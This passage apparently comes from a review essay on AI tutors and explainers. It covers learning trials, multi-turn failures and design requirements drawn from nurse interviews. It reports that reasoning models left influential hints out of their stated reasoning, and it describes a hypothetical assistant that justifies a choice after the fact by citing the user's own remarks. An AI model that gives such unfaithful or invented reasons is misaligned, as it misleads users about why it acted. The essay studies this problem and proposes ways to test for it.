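The review also describes an experiment that directly compared conversation with reading. In it, 124 people with a background in biology studied meiosis, a kind of cell division, using one of three tools: a conversational AI that drew on a textbook and replied with text and pictures, the same AI with text only, or a search tool for the textbook itself. People who used the text-only AI had the lowest scores, yet rated it easier and more engaging than the search tool. Adding pictures improved scores, but not above those of people who searched the textbook.

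The experiments on explaining predictions showed the same mismatch between ratings and test scores. A company that refines its tutoring mode based on which version students like could therefore make it worse at teaching.

#### Students who don't ask

A tutor can't adapt much to a student who says almost nothing. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) reports a two-year trial in 18 middle schools in Tennessee. Students in remedial mathematics practised on Khan Academy, an online learning site, with its AI tutor Khanmigo. The researchers had Khanmigo set to coach students rather than give answers.

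Achievement rose by 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations over a school year, about the same as the gain from Khan Academy practice without an AI tutor. Nearly all the students (96%) used Khanmigo at some point, but the typical student sent it nothing on two-thirds of practice days and wrote to it in 17% of the sessions that included a mistake. Most messages were bare answers or clicks on suggested prompts.

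The low expectations that Gilbert blamed in 1989 may be part of the reason. Embarrassment, boredom or the wish to finish the exercise may also contribute, and a better explainer would not remove those.

In an experiment with 90 programming students, a tutor that offered hints whenever a student seemed to be struggling led to no more learning than one that waited to be asked.

#### Counting the studies

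Reviewers disagree about how encouraging the evidence is overall. In *The education of an AI skeptic* (2026), the economist David Deming counted 75 studies of AI in education and judged 49 of them broadly positive, 16 mixed or null and 10 negative. To check whether researchers had hidden bad results, he looked at the 14 studies for which they had definitely published their plans in advance. Nine of these were positive, almost the same proportion as in the full set.

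That check is reassuring but weak, because with 14 studies the true proportion could easily be 25 percentage points higher or lower. *39 meta-analyses, 39 positive findings* (Barshay, 2026) also gives reason to distrust summaries that find only positive results. It reports an audit that found serious flaws in such summaries of research on AI in education.

We would learn little about a particular tutor even from a correct count. *Same researcher, opposite results* (Barshay, 2026) describes two studies that share a researcher but tested different AI tutors. One found hints that a little practice with AI might help struggling middle-school students, and the other found that an AI assistant made college students less engaged and lowered their grades.

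### Losing track of earlier turns

People seldom put everything an explainer needs into their first message. Someone might ask how a mortgage works, mention three messages later that they mean a fixed-rate one, and add later still that they plan to move in two years. A good explainer has to combine these details.

*LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) tested how well language models handle instructions that arrive over several turns. The researchers took tasks with complete instructions, such as writing code or solving mathematics problems, and split each set of instructions into small pieces. A simulated user then revealed at most one piece per turn. Across six kinds of task, 15 models and more than 200,000 simulated conversations, performance was on average 39% lower than when the model got the full instructions in one message.

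The models did worse mainly because they received the pieces over several turns, not because of how the pieces were worded. When the researchers put all the pieces into a single message, the models did almost as well as with the original instructions. Over several turns, they tended to guess at what was missing, offer a complete solution too early, and keep parts of it even after new information showed it was wrong.

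The assistants' best attempts got only about 15% worse, but the gap between good and bad attempts at the same task more than doubled. A user who has had one successful long conversation therefore can't count on the next one going well. Repeating all the earlier information in a final message recovered part of the loss, which suggests that users can get better results by summarising what they have said so far, or by starting a new chat with that summary.

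A program could check the answers to these tasks, which is usually not possible with explanations. The simulated user also never objected to a wrong assumption. A real person often would, though a learner may not be able to tell that the explainer has assumed something false. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and the 39% should not be taken as an estimate for their much stronger successors.

An explainer can also ignore what it has already said. *Explanations as Dialogues* (Mathur and Desai, 2026) describes a student called Kimi who gets the same type of algebra problem wrong three times. Each time, her AI tutor tells her to subtract 3 from both sides and then divide by 2. The instructions are correct, but Kimi gets the problems wrong because she misreads which term to isolate first. A human tutor would have noticed the repeated error and tried something else.

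Kimi is one of three fictional characters whose stories Mathur and Desai assembled from earlier research, so her case illustrates a possible failure but doesn't show how common it is. PEA would have avoided this failure because it recorded the strategies it had tried.

### Reasons that mention what you said

Mathur and Desai's second character, David, has a better experience. He is using an AI travel assistant to plan a weekend away, and has told it that he likes the outdoors, has a limited budget and is travelling with a child. When he asks why it recommended a particular destination, it explains that it put family-friendly parks ahead of cities because he had mentioned the child and the outdoors. David is satisfied and asks nothing more.

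This looks like what Moore and Paris wanted, because the assistant has used the dialogue history to fit its explanation to David's goals. But the explanation may still be false. The assistant might have picked the place because travel articles mention it often, and searched David's earlier messages for a suitable reason only after he asked. Mathur and Desai point out that David has no way to tell whether the explanation is true.

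The sentence about teeth in the tetracycline example had the same fault, but a programmer had to add it by hand. A language model can produce such reasons for any piece of advice, and they are particularly convincing when they draw on the user's own remarks. David knows that he made those remarks and can see that they support the recommendation, but this doesn't show that they influenced it.

A researcher can test this by changing what David said and rerunning the conversation. Suppose the assistant recommends a park in 18 of 20 runs of the original conversation and in 17 of 20 runs with the mention of the child removed. That mention then made little or no difference, whatever the assistant claimed. David's taste for the outdoors might have been enough by itself to produce the recommendation. Mentioning the child might also have been enough, and to check this the researcher would have to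 remove each remark separately and then both together. The user could try a rough version of this test in a fresh chat with memory switched off.

Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) used a similar method in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They tested two models that write out their reasoning before answering, giving them multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is A. When a model changed its answer to the hinted one, the hint had evidently influenced it, so a faithful account of its reasoning should have included the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's written reasoning included it in 25% of such cases on average, and DeepSeek R1's in 39%.

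The experiment measured real reasons that the models left out, whereas the reason David received may not have been real. The two faults are related, though, because a model that conceals why it chose an answer has to give some other reason instead. The researchers also examined the models' working rather than explanations written for a user, and both models are now old. Still, the result shows that a detailed, sensible account of a decision can omit the actual reason for it. In its constitution, Anthropic asks Claude not to deceive people about its reasoning, but such an instruction can't help if the model has no accurate access to its reasons.

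TalkToModel and its successors reduce this risk by computing the explanation separately. An assistant could similarly score destinations for David with a program that takes his preferences as inputs, then report the scores. No such program exists for most everyday questions, but the assistant could at least distinguish "this place suits a child" from "I chose it because you have a child". David can check the first claim himself, and it may be all he needs to plan his weekend.

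Margaret, Mathur and Desai's third character, has the opposite problem. She is 72 and uses a health app that advises her to discuss something with her doctor. When she asks why, the app lists her blood pressure readings, how often she reported fatigue, and a score for taking her medication. The list is accurate, but she reads it twice without understanding it and says nothing at her next appointment.

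### What nurses wanted, compared with the 1991 list

In *Leveraging generative AI for human understanding* (2026), Meske, Brenne and colleagues set out to help people in Margaret's position, especially those who must act on an AI's advice at work. They watched and interviewed six nursing staff in German home care during their shifts, and interviewed six AI experts. They used these findings and earlier theory to derive five requirements for AI that explains, and divided each into two design principles. Most of the requirements have a counterpart in Moore and Paris's 1991 list.

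| Requirement from the nurse study | What it involves | Closest requirements from 1991 |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretive sense-making | Explain why advice makes sense in the user's work, using knowledge of the field | Knowledge from multiple sources |
| Dynamic narrative interaction | Use plain language, contrasts, pictures or video, and let the user ask for clarification | Naturalness, responsiveness, flexibility |
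| Contextual plausibility | Leave out technical detail where that helps, without saying anything false | Fidelity |
| Personalised adaptation | Fit words, complexity and medium to the user's expertise, language, culture and disabilities | Sensitivity |
| Cognitive design | Control the flow of information so that it doesn't overwhelm people | No direct counterpart |

The 1991 list also included extensibility and portability, which mattered to people who had to program every type of question by hand. Language models have made both much easier. The last item on the list was a system that learns better strategies from its interactions with users. The nurse study has no clear equivalent of this, but it is still worth having.

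The nurses added practical details missing from the older list, such as videos showing how to apply a bandage and advice that sounded like a colleague's. They would accept longer explanations on quiet evening shifts, but wanted only "the bottom line" when they were busy. The same nurse therefore needs different answers at different times, which a user model that records only expertise and goals would not capture.

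The two lists differ most on fidelity. Moore and Paris put it first, while Meske and colleagues give priority to explanations that make sense to the user. Meske and colleagues report that the nurses never asked how an algorithm worked, and they take this as confirmation that technical fidelity is the wrong target for such users. But six people talking about their care work had little reason to raise the subject, and Margaret's question about what had worried the app was about the system's reasons.

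The principle is safer than that conclusion suggests, because Meske and colleagues let an explainer omit detail but not invent reasons. If the explanation accompanies a prediction, any factor it presents as decisive must really have been decisive. If it only explains a subject, it must be traceable to its sources. They also want stricter checks as the stakes rise. These requirements all agree with Moore and Paris.

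The rule is harder to apply to David's assistant. Meske and colleagues say an explanation need not be faithful to the inner workings of the language model that writes it. That is sensible when another program made the decision. In David's case, the same language model chose the destination and wrote the reason. If its workings were excluded, the reason could be checked only against whether parks suit children.

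Nobody tested explanations built on these principles, so the interviews can't show that they would help nurses. The researchers also took the five headings from theory before the fieldwork began, although they kept a separate group for observations that didn't fit. For an explainer that relies on follow-up questions, their most useful observation is that nurses who had recently immigrated often hesitated to ask anything because they were unsure of their German. Some staff also avoided written documentation for fear of making mistakes. These nurses may not type "Huh?" when an explanation confuses them, so the system would need to check their understanding itself, preferably in a language they are comfortable with.
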